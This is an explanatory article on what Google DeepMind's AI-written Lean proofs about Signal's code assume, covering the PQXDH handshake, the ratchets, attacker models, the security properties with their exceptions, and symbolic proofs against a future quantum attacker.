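# Assumptions and threat model of Google DeepMind's Lean proofs about Signal

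## Signal's protocol and the November 2026 proofs

Signal is a free messaging app that encrypts conversations so that only the participants, and not the organization that runs the servers, can read them. The Signal protocol, which WhatsApp and Google Messages also use, is the set of rules by which two phones agree on keys and encrypt messages. Signal's programmers maintain libsignal, a reference implementation of the protocol written mainly in the programming language Rust. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published mathematical proofs that a compiled program built on libsignal has certain security properties. AI agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language for stating and proving theorems, and a computer checked them.

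The proofs' value to Signal users depends on the exact wording of the theorems and on what the researchers assumed. Both are easier to understand with some knowledge of the protocol.

### A one-to-one conversation

Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob, whose phone may be switched off. Bob's app has prepared for this by uploading a set of public keys to Signal's server, while the matching private keys stay on his phone. The set includes a long-term identity key, which identifies Bob, a signed prekey, which the app replaces from time to time, and a stock of one-time prekeys, which the server hands out one by one. Since 2023 it has also included post-quantum keys, meant to withstand an attacker with a quantum computer. Bob's app signs the signed prekey and the post-quantum keys with his identity key, using the XEdDSA signature scheme, so that Alice's app can check that they come from the holder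 of that identity key.

The two apps agree on a first shared secret through a handshake called PQXDH. It combines two cryptographic primitives, which are basic building blocks such as ciphers, hash functions and key exchanges. The older one is Diffie–Hellman key exchange on an elliptic curve, which for Signal is Curve25519. Everyone knows a fixed point G on the curve and a rule for adding points. Alice picks a secret number a and publishes the point aG, and Bob picks b and publishes bG. Alice then computes a(bG) and Bob computes b(aG), which is the same point. Nobody knows a fast way for an eavesdropper who sees only aG and bG to compute that point on an ordinary computer.

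A large quantum computer could solve that problem quickly. PQXDH therefore adds a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM) of the Kyber family, whose security depends on a different problem that no known quantum method solves quickly. Alice's app uses Bob's post-quantum public key to generate a random secret and a ciphertext, and only Bob's private key can recover the secret from the ciphertext.

In the handshake, Alice's app fetches Bob's keys, checks the signatures, and makes a fresh key pair for this one occasion, the ephemeral key. Write IK for an identity key, SPK for the signed prekey, OPK for a one-time prekey, EK for the ephemeral key and SS for the secret from the KEM, with subscripts for Alice and Bob. The app then computes:

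```
DH1 = DH(IK_A, SPK_B)
DH2 = DH(EK_A, IK_B)
DH3 = DH(EK_A, SPK_B)
DH4 = DH(EK_A, OPK_B)
SK  = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4 ‖ SS)
```

The last line joins the five values end to end and uses a key derivation function (KDF) to turn them into a single key, SK. If the server has run out of Bob's one-time prekeys, the app leaves out DH4. DH1 and DH2 tie SK to the two identity keys. DH3 and DH4 involve only keys that the apps later delete, so someone who steals both identity keys afterwards cannot compute SK. Alice's app sends Bob her public keys, the KEM ciphertext and a first encrypted message. Once Bob's app comes online, it computes the same SK from its private keys.

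Signal describes the post-quantum part as an additional round of key agreement, whose result the apps mix into the initial secret material. This protects against an attacker who records traffic today and gets a quantum computer later, who could then recompute every DH value but would lack SS. But Alice's and Bob's authentication still depends on the elliptic curve, so someone who already had a quantum computer during the handshake could pose as one of them.

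From SK onward the apps keep changing keys. Until 2025 they did so with the Double Ratchet alone. For every message, the sender's app runs its current chain key CK through a one-way function that yields a message key MK and the next chain key:

```
(CK_next, MK) = KDF(CK)
```

The app derives keys from MK, encrypts the message with the cipher AES, and adds an authentication tag using HMAC, which is built on a hash function. Then it deletes the old keys. A thief who copies the chain key from Bob's phone on Tuesday cannot reverse the key derivation to read Monday's messages, a property called forward secrecy.

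The thief could still run the function forward and read later messages on that chain. To prevent this, the apps put a new Diffie–Hellman public key into their messages each time the conversation changes direction, and both sides mix the resulting shared point into a root key from which new chains start. Someone who copied the old keys but no longer has access to either phone cannot compute that point, so the conversation becomes secure again, a property called post-compromise security. However, an attacker with a quantum computer could compute each new point from the public keys in the traffic, and the session would then never "heal," as Signal puts it.

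Signal's remedy was to add a second ratchet that uses a KEM in place of Diffie–Hellman. KEM keys are over a kilobyte, compared with 32 bytes for a point on the curve, so the apps send them in pieces over many messages. The engineers left the Double Ratchet largely unchanged and ran the new one beside it, according to an Ars Technica article that security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes in *Signal’s Post-Quantum Cryptographic Implementation* on Schneier on Security. For each message, the app takes one key from each ratchet and mixes the two in a key derivation function, so an attacker has to obtain both. The combination is called the Triple Ratchet, and the new ratchet has its own library, spqr.

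### What a theorem in Lean establishes

Lean is a programming language and also a proof assistant, that is, software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist, created it. A very small theorem looks like this:

```
theorem add_comm (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a
```

The variables and any premises, here two natural numbers a and b, come before the second colon, and the claim comes after it. A proof must follow, and it can be any length. In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means mechanically checking that an expression has the right type. The Lean kernel, a small program at the center of the system, does this for every step.

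The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician worked on it for years or a language model produced it on its thousandth attempt. This makes it reasonable to let AI agents write proofs too long for anyone to read. Ganglani (2026) points out in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that nobody has to take DeepMind's word that the proof is valid, because they only need to trust Lean's small checker.

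Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement matches what its author intended, and the difference can be large even in simple cases. An AI model rewrote zlib, a widely used C compression library, as a Lean program, then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes returns the original at every compression level. The theorem doesn't cover larger files or the C version, which could still have bugs. It doesn't even imply that the program makes files smaller, since two programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation. These limits are not defects in the proof, but guarantees about larger files or the C code would require another theorem.

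Premises limit a theorem in a similar way. A reader can conclude Q from "if P, then Q" only with separate grounds for believing P. If P can never be true, the statement holds whatever Q is, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. For a theorem about encryption, P has to describe the attacker's powers, the strength of the primitives and the behavior of the machine. Q also has to suit the purpose. Proving secrecy doesn't show that a messaging program delivers messages, since a program that crashed before sending anything would keep every message secret.

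### The announcement of 10 November 2026

Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri of Google DeepMind announced the proofs on the company's blog in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026). The technical paper has nine authors, with Chaudhuri listed first and Kohli last. The other seven are Andrew Ferraiuolo, Anton Kovsharov, Tej Chajed and Charles Sutton, also of Google DeepMind, and Sam Schlesinger, Karn Seth and Jonathan Katz of Google.

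*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework with three parts. An agent under human guidance writes specifications in Lean, which formally state what must be proved. A formal description of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processor architecture, also in Lean, defines what each instruction does. A team of autonomous agents searches for proofs, and the framework keeps a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents run on Google's Gemini models and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof.

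According to the paper's abstract, the proofs cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet and establish forward secrecy, authentication, post-compromise security and handshake secrecy. Roughly, authentication means that a message that appears to come from Alice does come from her, and handshake secrecy means that the attacker does not learn the secret agreed in the handshake. The formal versions are more exact and have more qualifications. VPNLab's editorial team (2026), in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, counts ten theorems.

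Katriel Cohn-Gordon and colleagues published a formal analysis of Signal's protocol as early as 2016, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026). Signal worked with the verification company Cryspen when it designed PQXDH and later the post-quantum ratchet. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes models of PQXDH in two automated tools, ProVerif and CryptoVerif, and ProVerif models of the ratchet that Signal's own engineers modified as the design changed. Such work can show that a design is sound, but not that the program on a phone follows it, and programmers make many of their mistakes when turning a design into code.

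Chaudhuri and colleagues claim that theirs are the first proofs to connect protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Using unmodified code matters because a team can make verification much easier by writing a new program with the proof in mind, but then the theorem is about a program that few people run. A separate public project, Signal Shot, also aims to verify Signal's code in Lean. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, presented it in June 2026 as a "moonshot." The project's plan is to translate the Rust source code into Lean, whereas DeepMind's theorems concern the machine instructions the compiler produces.

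The work took four weeks and found no new vulnerability in the parts of the protocol it covered, according to a Wired report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. For the covered code, this is stronger than the same result from an ordinary audit, because auditors can miss bugs, while a proof rules out every bug that would violate the stated property, including bugs nobody has thought of. It does not rule out other kinds of bugs or bugs in other code.

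To test the method, the researchers put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into test copies of the program. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the agents produced machine-checked proofs that each bug violated one of the security theorems. So the specifications are at least strict enough to exclude those two mistakes. Wired says only that the protocol with the bugs restored "could not be formally verified," which would be weaker evidence, because a search for a proof can fail for many reasons.

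VPNLab's editorial team quotes Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, as saying that the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees. Kret did not claim certainty, but some coverage went further. Ganglani objects in particular to the interpretation that Signal now has "zero bugs," and notes that the proofs did not address crashes, memory leaks or the Signal app as a whole.

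### From an accepted proof to a safe message

Getting from "Lean accepts the proof" to "my messages are safe" requires five premises. If any of them is false, the messages may still be safe, but the theorem no longer shows it.

A theorem covers a real attacker only if that attacker has no powers beyond those the theorem assumes. For example, Alice gets Bob's identity key from a server, and if someone replaces it on the way, she sets up a correctly encrypted session with the wrong person. Symbolic Software (2026) ran this case through Verifpal, a tool for analyzing protocols, with an attacker who could replace both users' identity keys. It tested confidentiality and authentication for each of three messages, and all six properties failed. The company calls this the expected result, since ratcheting cannot make up for false identity keys. Signal lets users compare a "safety number" to detect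 such a swap, but few theorems about a protocol can ensure that they do. Other attackers bypass the cryptography. Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on Schneier's post, argued that an operating system with access to the readable text in the user interface does not have to break the encryption. DeepMind's proofs also leave out side channels, the leaks of information through a program's timing or power use.

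The theorems also assume that the cryptographic primitives are secure. Nobody has proved that the elliptic-curve problem or the lattice problem behind Kyber is hard. Cryptographers believe both are hard because long, public efforts to solve them quickly have failed. The form of the assumption varies between theorems. EconoTimes reports that the proofs about PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet under explicit assumptions of this kind cover only attackers with classical computers, and that handshake secrecy against a future quantum attacker comes from a separate proof in a more idealized model.

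For the proofs to apply to a phone app, the app must also run the verified program or match it in every respect that matters. The researchers verified a small command-line program, the harness, which they linked with libsignal and compiled for ARM Linux. They did not verify the Android or iOS app. VPNLab's editorial team reports that the researchers expect the results to carry over where an app runs the same protocol code unchanged, but they have not proved this. The work did not cover WhatsApp's software.

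A proof about machine instructions also assumes that a human-written description of what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory is accurate. If a real ARM chip departs from that description on an instruction the program uses, the theorem applies to a slightly different machine from the one Bob is using.

Last, the specification has to express what its authors meant. According to the announcement, human experts reviewed every specification. Ganglani considers this the step on which the whole claim depends, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is worthless. A definition slightly weaker than its name suggests is a greater danger than a glaring error. For instance, a theorem called "forward secrecy" might cover the theft of some keys but not others that a reader would expect it to cover, and the kernel would still accept its proof.

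## The attacker and the security properties

A security theorem holds against an attacker with specified powers. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes the attacker in DeepMind's theorems as someone who runs both the network and the servers, and can also take long-term keys or copy the entire state of one party. Few real attackers can do all of this, but a theorem that holds against such an attacker also holds against anyone with fewer of these powers, such as a person who only listens in on a café's Wi-Fi.

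### The attacker's powers

Every message between Alice and Bob passes through the attacker, who can read it, delay it, drop it, change it, or deliver it twice or out of order. The attacker can also send Bob its own messages. Protocol researchers call this the Dolev-Yao model, after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who introduced it in the early 1980s.

Controlling the servers gives the attacker limited extra power, because Signal's server mostly passes on ciphertexts and public keys. The attacker could falsely report that Bob's one-time prekeys have run out, so that Alice's app leaves DH4 out of the handshake. They could not pass off their own signed prekey as Bob's, because the signature would not match the identity key that Alice's app has for Bob.

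In October 2026 the US Attorney's Office in Washington demanded account information from Signal for four phone numbers. The anoni.net community reports that only one of them had an account, and that Signal handed over the time it was created and the date it last connected, which gives an idea of what the real servers store. The attacker in the theorems is much stronger than a prosecutor with a subpoena, because it can record and alter live traffic. However, the properties that DeepMind proved concern the content and origin of messages, not whether an account exists or which day a phone connected.

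The attacker can also steal secrets, and the effect depends on which ones it steals. Bob's identity key normally stays the same while he remains registered. His app uses it in handshakes, not to encrypt individual messages, so a thief who has only this key cannot read an existing session but could pose as Bob in a new one. A session's state changes with every message. In the Double Ratchet, it includes the root key, the current chain keys, the private half of the newest Diffie–Hellman key, and any message keys the app has kept for messages that have not yet arrived. The Triple Ratchet adds the secrets of the post-quantum ratchet. A thief who copies this state can read the current session for a while but cannot sign new prekeys in Bob's name.

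A theft in this sense is a copy made at one moment. Someone who keeps reading the phone's memory in effect repeats the theft before every message, and no key-changing scheme protects against that.

DeepMind proved some theorems in a symbolic model and others in a computational one. The attacker usually controls the network in both kinds of model, but what it can compute differs. In a symbolic model, messages are formal terms, and the attacker can only apply a fixed list of rules to them, such as splitting a pair into its two halves or decrypting a ciphertext if it has the key. It cannot guess a key or find a weakness in a cipher. In a computational model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any efficient algorithm. Such an algorithm may succeed by a lucky guess, so the theorem bounds its chance of success. Neither the anoni.net community nor EconoTimes specifies whether the two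 groups of theorems allow exactly the same thefts at the same times.

### The properties and their exceptions

If the attacker can steal keys, no security property holds without exceptions, because someone who steals the key to a message can read it however good the protocol is. Cryptographers call this a trivial win, and they exclude it by listing the combinations of thefts and targets that do not count as a break. The list has to cover every trivial win, or no protocol can satisfy the property. But if it also covers attacks that a protocol could prevent, the theorem can hold despite a real weakness and guarantee less than its name suggests.

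Researchers who study messaging protocols generally define the properties roughly as follows. DeepMind's results depend on its own Lean definitions, whose exceptions may differ somewhat.

Confidentiality means that the attacker learns nothing about the content of a message except its length. In a symbolic model, this is the condition that the attacker can never derive the term that stands for the message. In a computational model, cryptographers define it through a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. A secret coin flip b decides which of them Alice's app encrypts. The attacker sees the ciphertext, uses whatever other powers it has, and outputs a guess b′. Its advantage is

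```
Adv = | Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2 |
```

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who can read the message has an advantage of 1/2. Confidentiality holds if the advantage is negligible for every efficient attacker. The attacker is not allowed to steal the message key or a state from which it can compute that key, or to get Bob's app to decrypt the ciphertext in question and reveal the result.

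Authentication means that if Bob's app accepts a message as coming from Alice in a given session, Alice's app must have already sent exactly that message in that session. Stricter versions also require Bob's app to accept each message only once, which rules out replays. The guarantee doesn't apply if a theft before Bob's app accepts the message gives the attacker the keys for it. It still applies after a later theft, which cannot help anyone forge a message that Bob's app has already accepted.

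The exception is wider than it may look because Signal's apps authenticate messages with HMAC, which uses the same key to make and check a tag. An attacker with a copy of Bob's session state can therefore forge messages to Bob in Alice's name, even without access to Alice's phone.

Handshake secrecy means that the attacker does not learn SK. A computational definition usually requires that the attacker cannot distinguish SK from a random string of the same length, because even half a key would be useful. In a symbolic model, the attacker either derives all of SK or learns nothing about it. The separate proof about a future quantum attacker, which EconoTimes mentions, uses a symbolic model.

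An attacker who has all the private keys that Bob's app uses in the handshake can compute SK just as the app does, so the definition has to exclude that case. For identity keys, the time of the theft also matters. Stealing identity keys after the apps have deleted the shorter-lived keys does not reveal SK. But an attacker who steals Bob's identity key before the handshake and also controls the server can sign their own prekeys and complete the handshake in Bob's place. An exact definition must therefore record when the attacker obtained each key.

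Forward secrecy means that if the attacker copies a party's keys at time t, every message that both apps had finished processing before t must remain confidential, even if the attacker recorded all the ciphertexts. This doesn't cover messages still delayed at time t. If Alice sends two messages in a row and Bob's app receives the later one first, it stores the key for the missing one until that message arrives. An attacker who copies Bob's state in the meantime also gets the stored key, and using it to read the delayed message is a trivial win.

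Two theorems called forward secrecy can also differ in what they let the attacker steal. In the model in Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages*, the attacker gets both users' long-term private keys after the last message, and all three messages stay confidential. Those keys do not include the root key or the chain keys, so this test is milder than the one in DeepMind's theorems, which let the attacker copy a party's whole state.

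*From Specs to Apps* (Said and Morio, 2026) defines post-compromise security as the guarantee that future messages can become secure again after someone has copied the current state and a "healing period" has passed. The guarantee doesn't cover a second theft or interference during the healing period. The anoni.net community reports a similar condition in DeepMind's version, where protection returns only if the attacker does not actively interfere at the next key update.

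### Ten messages and one theft

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns sending messages. Alice sends messages 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, Bob sends the even-numbered ones, and all of them arrive in order. Just after Bob's app processes message 5, a thief copies its session state and then loses access to the phone. The thief has recorded all the ciphertexts so far and keeps recording, but does not change any traffic.

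When Bob's app processes message 5, it immediately makes a new key pair for the reply. Call its private half b1. The thief's copy contains b1, and the traffic contains all the public keys. Write a1 for the private key behind the public key that Alice sent with message 5, a2 and a3 for the ones her app makes later, and b2 and b3 for Bob's later ones. The Double Ratchet then behaves as follows:

| Message | Sender | New shared point behind its key | Can the thief read it? |
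|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Alice and Bob in turn | earlier points; Bob's app has deleted the keys | No, because of forward secrecy |
| 6 | Bob | a1·b1·G | Yes |
| 7 | Alice | a2·b1·G | Yes |
| 8 | Bob | a2·b2·G | No, because of post-compromise security |
| 9 | Alice | a3·b2·G | No, for the same reason |
| 10 | Bob | a3·b3·G | No, for the same reason |

The thief can read message 6 because its chain key is in the stolen state. The thief can also read message 7, even though Alice's app has made a fresh key, a2, for it. Her app combines a2 with Bob's public key b1·G, and the thief, who knows b1, can multiply it by a2·G from the traffic to get the same point. Bob's app replaces b1 with b2 only when it processes message 7. To read message 8, the thief would need a2 or b2 and has neither. The apps mix each new point into the root key, so the thief can't compute the keys for later chains either.

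Plain confidentiality, which makes no claim about thefts, would cover all ten messages if nobody stole anything. Because of the theft, messages 6 and 7 fall under its exceptions. The same goes for authentication. The messages the apps accepted before the theft were genuine. Right after the theft, the thief has the keys to write to either user in the other's name, but not the keys for the chains that begin with message 8.

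This recovery requires that Alice's real message 7 reach Bob, that his phone generate b2 from randomness the thief cannot predict, and that the real message 8 reach Alice. If the thief instead uses the stolen keys to put their own public key into the exchange, the app at the other end will share its next secret with the thief. The thief could then stay between Alice and Bob indefinitely, and exchanging new keys would not restore security.

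Recovery requires a new key, regardless of how many messages are sent or how much time passes after the theft. If Bob sent all five remaining messages without hearing from Alice, his app would not make a new key, and the thief could read them all. If the thief had copied Alice's state instead of Bob's after message 5, only message 6 would be exposed, because her app makes a new key for message 7. The table follows from the rules of the Double Ratchet, but a formal theorem can place recovery somewhat later to keep its statement manageable. The published accounts of DeepMind's theorem do not give the exact message at which it places recovery.

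The thief in this example has only ordinary computers. Against a thief with a quantum computer, recovery would depend on the post-quantum ratchet. That ratchet sends its keys in pieces, so ten messages would probably not be enough for a full exchange. According to the anoni.net community, DeepMind proved only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the older Double Ratchet, not that it recovers from a theft by a quantum attacker.

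Even against ordinary computers, a theorem that one session recovers can be true when the conversation as a whole does not recover. Two phones can have more than one session with each other, and a layer of software called Sesame creates, deletes and chooses between them, for example after a message fails to decrypt. Said and Morio note that this rules out some stronger forms of post-compromise security. They modeled Signal and WhatsApp Web in Tamarin, an automated tool for analyzing protocols, and reproduced a known counterexample for the whole conversation in both models. If the thief also took Bob's identity key, for instance, it could open a new session as Bob even if the old session had recovered.

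### Identity keys

The anoni.net community reports that DeepMind's theorems assume from the start that Alice and Bob have each other's real identity keys, so they do not cover how two people confirm each other's identity on first contact. This assumption also explains why the attacker can control the server without being able to impersonate everyone.

In its Verifpal analysis, Symbolic Software ran the same protocol with and without this assumption. Five of the six properties held when the attacker could not replace identity keys, but all six failed when the attacker could. The model used the Double Ratchet with X3DH, the predecessor of PQXDH, but a post-quantum key exchange would not help, since Alice and Bob would each complete it with the attacker.

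The only property that failed with genuine keys was the authentication of Alice's first message. Symbolic Software says this happens because Bob may be offline when Alice writes, so his app cannot fully authenticate the message until he has replied and the ratchet has completed a round trip. The company considers this a documented trade-off, not a vulnerability. The result concerns X3DH and a different formal definition, so it doesn't show how DeepMind's authentication theorem treats the first message.

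Assuming that identity keys are correct is normal in this field and hard to avoid, because a public key is just a number, and nothing in it shows that it belongs to the Bob whom Alice knows. She has to confirm this another way, such as by comparing safety numbers with him in person. The assumption can also stop holding later. If Bob loses his phone and registers again, his app may create a new identity key, which Alice also needs to verify.

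Many users never compare safety numbers, so Signal has tried to automate some of the checking. According to Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, Signal added automatic key verification in August 2026, but AlphaProof Code did not assess how this feature works in the finished app. If a user has not checked a contact's key by hand, protection against a substituted key therefore depends on software that the theorems do not cover.

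### Attacks on the phone

Even when users have the right keys, an attacker may prefer to attack the phone. A reader signing as JG6 wrote under Schneier's post, "If you don't have end-point security, you've got worse than nothing." Clive Robinson agreed, and argued that a strong link in a weak chain can do more harm than the weak links, because people talk about the strong link and neglect the system as a whole. He would encrypt and decrypt on a separate device from the one that communicates with the network.

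This is a sound warning to users, but it fails as an objection to the theorems, which don't cover an attacker who can see Bob's screen. "Worse than nothing" is also too strong. Whoever controls a network can copy the unencrypted conversations of everyone who uses it, but to read encrypted ones they have to get into phones, which usually takes more effort per person and carries a greater risk of discovery. Robinson's concern about operating systems is harder to answer this way, because the maker of an operating system can reach millions of phones with one update.

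The theorems also apply to some attacks on phones. If someone copies the session state from Bob's phone, forward secrecy and post-compromise security limit the damage, but only for messages that the attacker intercepts on the network. In the ten-message example, forward secrecy keeps the recorded ciphertexts of messages 1 to 5 unreadable, but the same five messages may still be in the chat history on Bob's phone, where a thief who can open that history can read them without any of the deleted keys.

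An attacker can also read a victim's messages without breaking the encryption, by linking their own device to the victim's account. Antipov points to this as a known method of stealing chats. Signal lets users link additional devices, such as a laptop, to receive their messages, so the victim's contacts then encrypt messages for the attacker's device as well. DeepMind's theorems about the machine code do not cover this case because they apply only when each party uses a single device.

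## Theorems that treat the cryptography as perfect

The symbolic model goes back to *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, which Dolev and Yao published in 1983. They wanted to find protocols that fail even when nobody breaks the encryption. In one of their examples, Alice encrypts a message with Bob's public key and sends it with her name attached. Bob's computer decrypts the message and, as a receipt, sends it back encrypted with the named sender's public key. An attacker, Zoe, intercepts Alice's message, replaces Alice's name with her own and forwards it to Bob. Bob's computer then sends Zoe the message encrypted with her public key, and she decrypts it with her private key.

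Dolev and Yao treated encryption as unbreakable, since a stronger cipher would not have helped. They limited the attacker to a short list of operations and showed, for some simple two-party protocols, how to decide whether any sequence of those operations reveals the message.

### Terms and deduction rules

In a symbolic model, a message is a term, which is an expression that records how someone built the message. Letters such as m and k stand for values that somebody chose, and enc(m, k) is m encrypted with the key k. A term has no bits and no length. Two terms are equal only if they have the same structure or the model contains an equation between them, so two different ciphertexts never coincide by accident.

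The attacker starts with some terms and derives more by fixed rules. A typical list for a messaging protocol looks like this:

| The attacker has | The attacker can derive |
|---|---|
| t and u | the pair ⟨t, u⟩ |
| ⟨t, u⟩ | t and u |
| t and k | enc(t, k) |
| enc(t, k) and k | t |
| t | f(t), for each one-way function f in the protocol |
| a number a and a point P | the point a·P |

The attacker can also make up new values. The model must include the equation a·(b·G) = b·(a·G) for Diffie–Hellman, because otherwise Alice and Bob could not compute the same secret.

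In the model, a ciphertext can be decrypted only with its key, because the only rule that decrypts enc(t, k) requires k. No rule allows guessing k or spotting a pattern in the ciphertext. The cipher's security is therefore true by definition in the model, whereas for a real cipher it is a belief based on years of failed attacks.

Researchers still use this approach. *LeanDY* (2026), published four months before DeepMind's paper, describes another way to verify protocols symbolically in Lean.

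### A small secrecy proof

The rules are enough to prove a simple case of forward secrecy. Suppose Alice's app has the chain key c on Monday. It derives the message key msg(c) and the next chain key next(c), encrypts the message m, and deletes c and msg(c). On Tuesday a thief who recorded the ciphertext copies next(c) from her phone. The thief now has two terms:

```
K = { enc(m, msg(c)), next(c) }
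```

The claim is that the thief can never derive m. The proof needs a property that every term in K has, every rule preserves, and m lacks. Checking a few derivations would not be enough, because the rules produce infinitely many terms.

We call a term harmless if m and c occur in it only inside the expressions enc(m, msg(c)) and next(c), or not at all. Both terms in K are harmless, and so are any values the thief makes up. Pairing harmless terms, encrypting one with another, or applying a one-way function to one gives a harmless term. Splitting a harmless pair gives two harmless terms. The example involves no points on a curve, so decryption is the only operation left to check.

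To decrypt enc(m, msg(c)), the thief needs msg(c). That key is not harmless, because c occurs in it outside the two permitted expressions, so the thief cannot have derived it in an earlier step. Decrypting any other harmless ciphertext yields only harmless contents. Every term the thief can derive is therefore harmless, so the thief can never derive m, which is not harmless.

The proof depends on there being no rule that leads from next(c) back to c. In a computational proof, the researcher would have to state an assumption about the key derivation function and calculate how much that assumption limits the attacker's chance of success.

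### Attackers who send messages

The thief in this example only listens. An active attacker can also make the apps do things, as Zoe did when she got Bob's computer to decrypt Alice's message for her. A symbolic model therefore adds a rule for each step of the protocol. If the attacker can derive a term that Bob's app accepts in its current state, the attacker also gets whatever the app sends in reply. The proof must cover every order in which the attacker could deliver messages, across all the sessions that the theorem allows.

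Tools that search for attacks automatically can struggle with larger protocol models. Symbolic Software explains that Verifpal replaces values in a protocol with candidates from the attacker's knowledge and checks what each combination reveals. The number of combinations grows rapidly with the size of the model, and earlier versions of Verifpal never finished analyzing the Signal model. The analysis that did finish covers three messages.

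Other tools can analyze conversations of any length. In *A Formal Analysis of the iMessage PQ3 Messaging Protocol*, Basin used the symbolic tool Tamarin on Apple's iMessage protocol. The proof covers any number of parallel runs, each of any length. Many researchers had believed that symbolic tools could handle looping protocols such as Signal's only with artificial restrictions.

Lean can also express claims about conversations of any length, and induction can prove them, just as the argument about harmless terms covers any number of deduction steps. But a person or an AI agent has to find the property that every step preserves. For a real protocol, this property is much more complicated than the one above because it has to describe everything the apps might store or send.

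### The published symbolic theorems

The press coverage does not make clear how many of DeepMind's theorems are symbolic. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* gives a total of ten theorems without dividing it between the symbolic and computational models. EconoTimes describes only one symbolic theorem, the one about a future quantum attacker. Chaudhuri and colleagues present the symbolic and computational proofs in separate parts of their paper.

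EconoTimes lists message confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security under the computational analyses. There may also be symbolic theorems about the same properties, because researchers often prove a property in both models.

When the researchers restored two old bugs in the code, the agents proved that each bug violated a symbolic theorem. A theorem about the protocol's design alone would have remained true, so at least some of the symbolic theorems must describe the behavior of the compiled program.

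In general, a symbolic theorem about handshake secrecy has this form:

```
If    Alice's app completes a handshake using Bob's genuine identity key,
and   the attacker commits none of the excluded thefts,
then  the attacker can never derive SK.
```

Under this theorem, the attacker cannot work out the secret that the two apps agree on by combining anything it sees, sends or is allowed to steal. The press accounts do not list which thefts DeepMind excluded for this theorem.

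The assumption of perfect cryptography is in the definition of "derive," whose rules include no way to break a primitive. It does not appear in any of the three lines, so someone who reads only the premises of a symbolic theorem can easily miss it.

### A quantum attacker who comes later

To model an attacker who records traffic now and gets a quantum computer later, researchers usually divide time into two phases. In the first phase, the apps complete their handshake and the attacker has only the ordinary rules. In the second, the attacker keeps everything they recorded and gains a rule that breaks the elliptic curve:

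```
from a·G derive a
```

The accounts of DeepMind's theorem do not describe its Lean encoding of the attacker, but the two-phase version shows what such a theorem has to establish.

With the new rule, the attacker can derive DH1 to DH4, which are four of the five inputs to SK. The attacker has the fifth input, SS, only inside the KEM ciphertext. The rule for opening that ciphertext requires Bob's post-quantum private key, which breaking the elliptic curve does not reveal.

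This argument assumes that the KEM and the key derivation function will both withstand quantum computers for as long as the conversation matters. An attacker who could predict the function's output without SS would not need to break the KEM. The argument also assumes that Bob's post-quantum private key stays secret until his app deletes it. An attacker who copies the key before then can later use a quantum computer to compute the function's other four inputs.

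The signature on Bob's post-quantum key depends on the elliptic curve, but it only has to remain secure until Alice's app has checked it. Before then, an attacker who could break the curve could sign a post-quantum key of their own and have Alice's app send them SS. A signature forged years later cannot change a completed handshake.

A theorem of this kind therefore covers earlier handshakes even if an attacker later gets a quantum computer that can break the curve. Handshakes that begin once the attacker has that computer don't meet the theorem's premises. Signal would have to replace the signature scheme before then, and someone would have to prove a new theorem about the changed protocol.

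The new rule makes the attacker stronger than a real one, because it lets the attacker break any number of curve keys without the time and money a quantum computer would need for each. However, the model omits a quantum computer's ability to speed up the search for a symmetric key, because symbolic models don't represent key guessing at all. For a 256-bit key, the speedup reduces the search from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still far out of reach, but it would matter for a short key.

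Antipov writes that some of the proofs account for a quantum attacker, but that they do not fully confirm post-quantum security. He refers to more than one proof, so there may be more such theorems than the one EconoTimes describes. Either way, a theorem about handshake secrecy does not show that a conversation regains its security after a theft.

### What the rules leave out

Real cryptographic operations have properties that a short list of rules leaves out. On Curve25519, for example, the apps' calculation of a·P gives zero for a few unusual points P, whatever the private key a is. An attacker who gets an app to accept such a point knows the result in advance. In the model, a·P always contains a, so a proof that uses only the rules above would miss the problem. Some models include an equation for these points, but researchers have to know about the problem to add one.

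Some ciphers combine the text with a stream of key bits, so an attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext also flips that bit of the text, without knowing the key. No rule in the list lets the attacker turn enc(t, k) into the encryption of a slightly different text. Signal's apps guard against such changes by checking an HMAC tag. But in a model that treats every ciphertext as tamper-proof, a proof of authentication could succeed even for a program that omits the tag.

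A theorem about a compiled program also needs a definition of which bytes correspond to which term, because the program handles bytes and the attacker's rules apply to terms. The pairs ⟨ab, c⟩ and ⟨a, bc⟩ are different terms, but if a program joins the parts end to end, both become the bytes abc. An attacker might then get an app to read one message as another. Fixed lengths or explicit separators remove the ambiguity, and the proof has to show or assume that the code uses them correctly.

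The model also cannot represent partial leaks, because SK is a single indivisible term. If a flaw revealed 200 of the 256 bits of SK, an attacker could find the remaining 56 by trying at most 2^56 possibilities, which is practical with specialized hardware.

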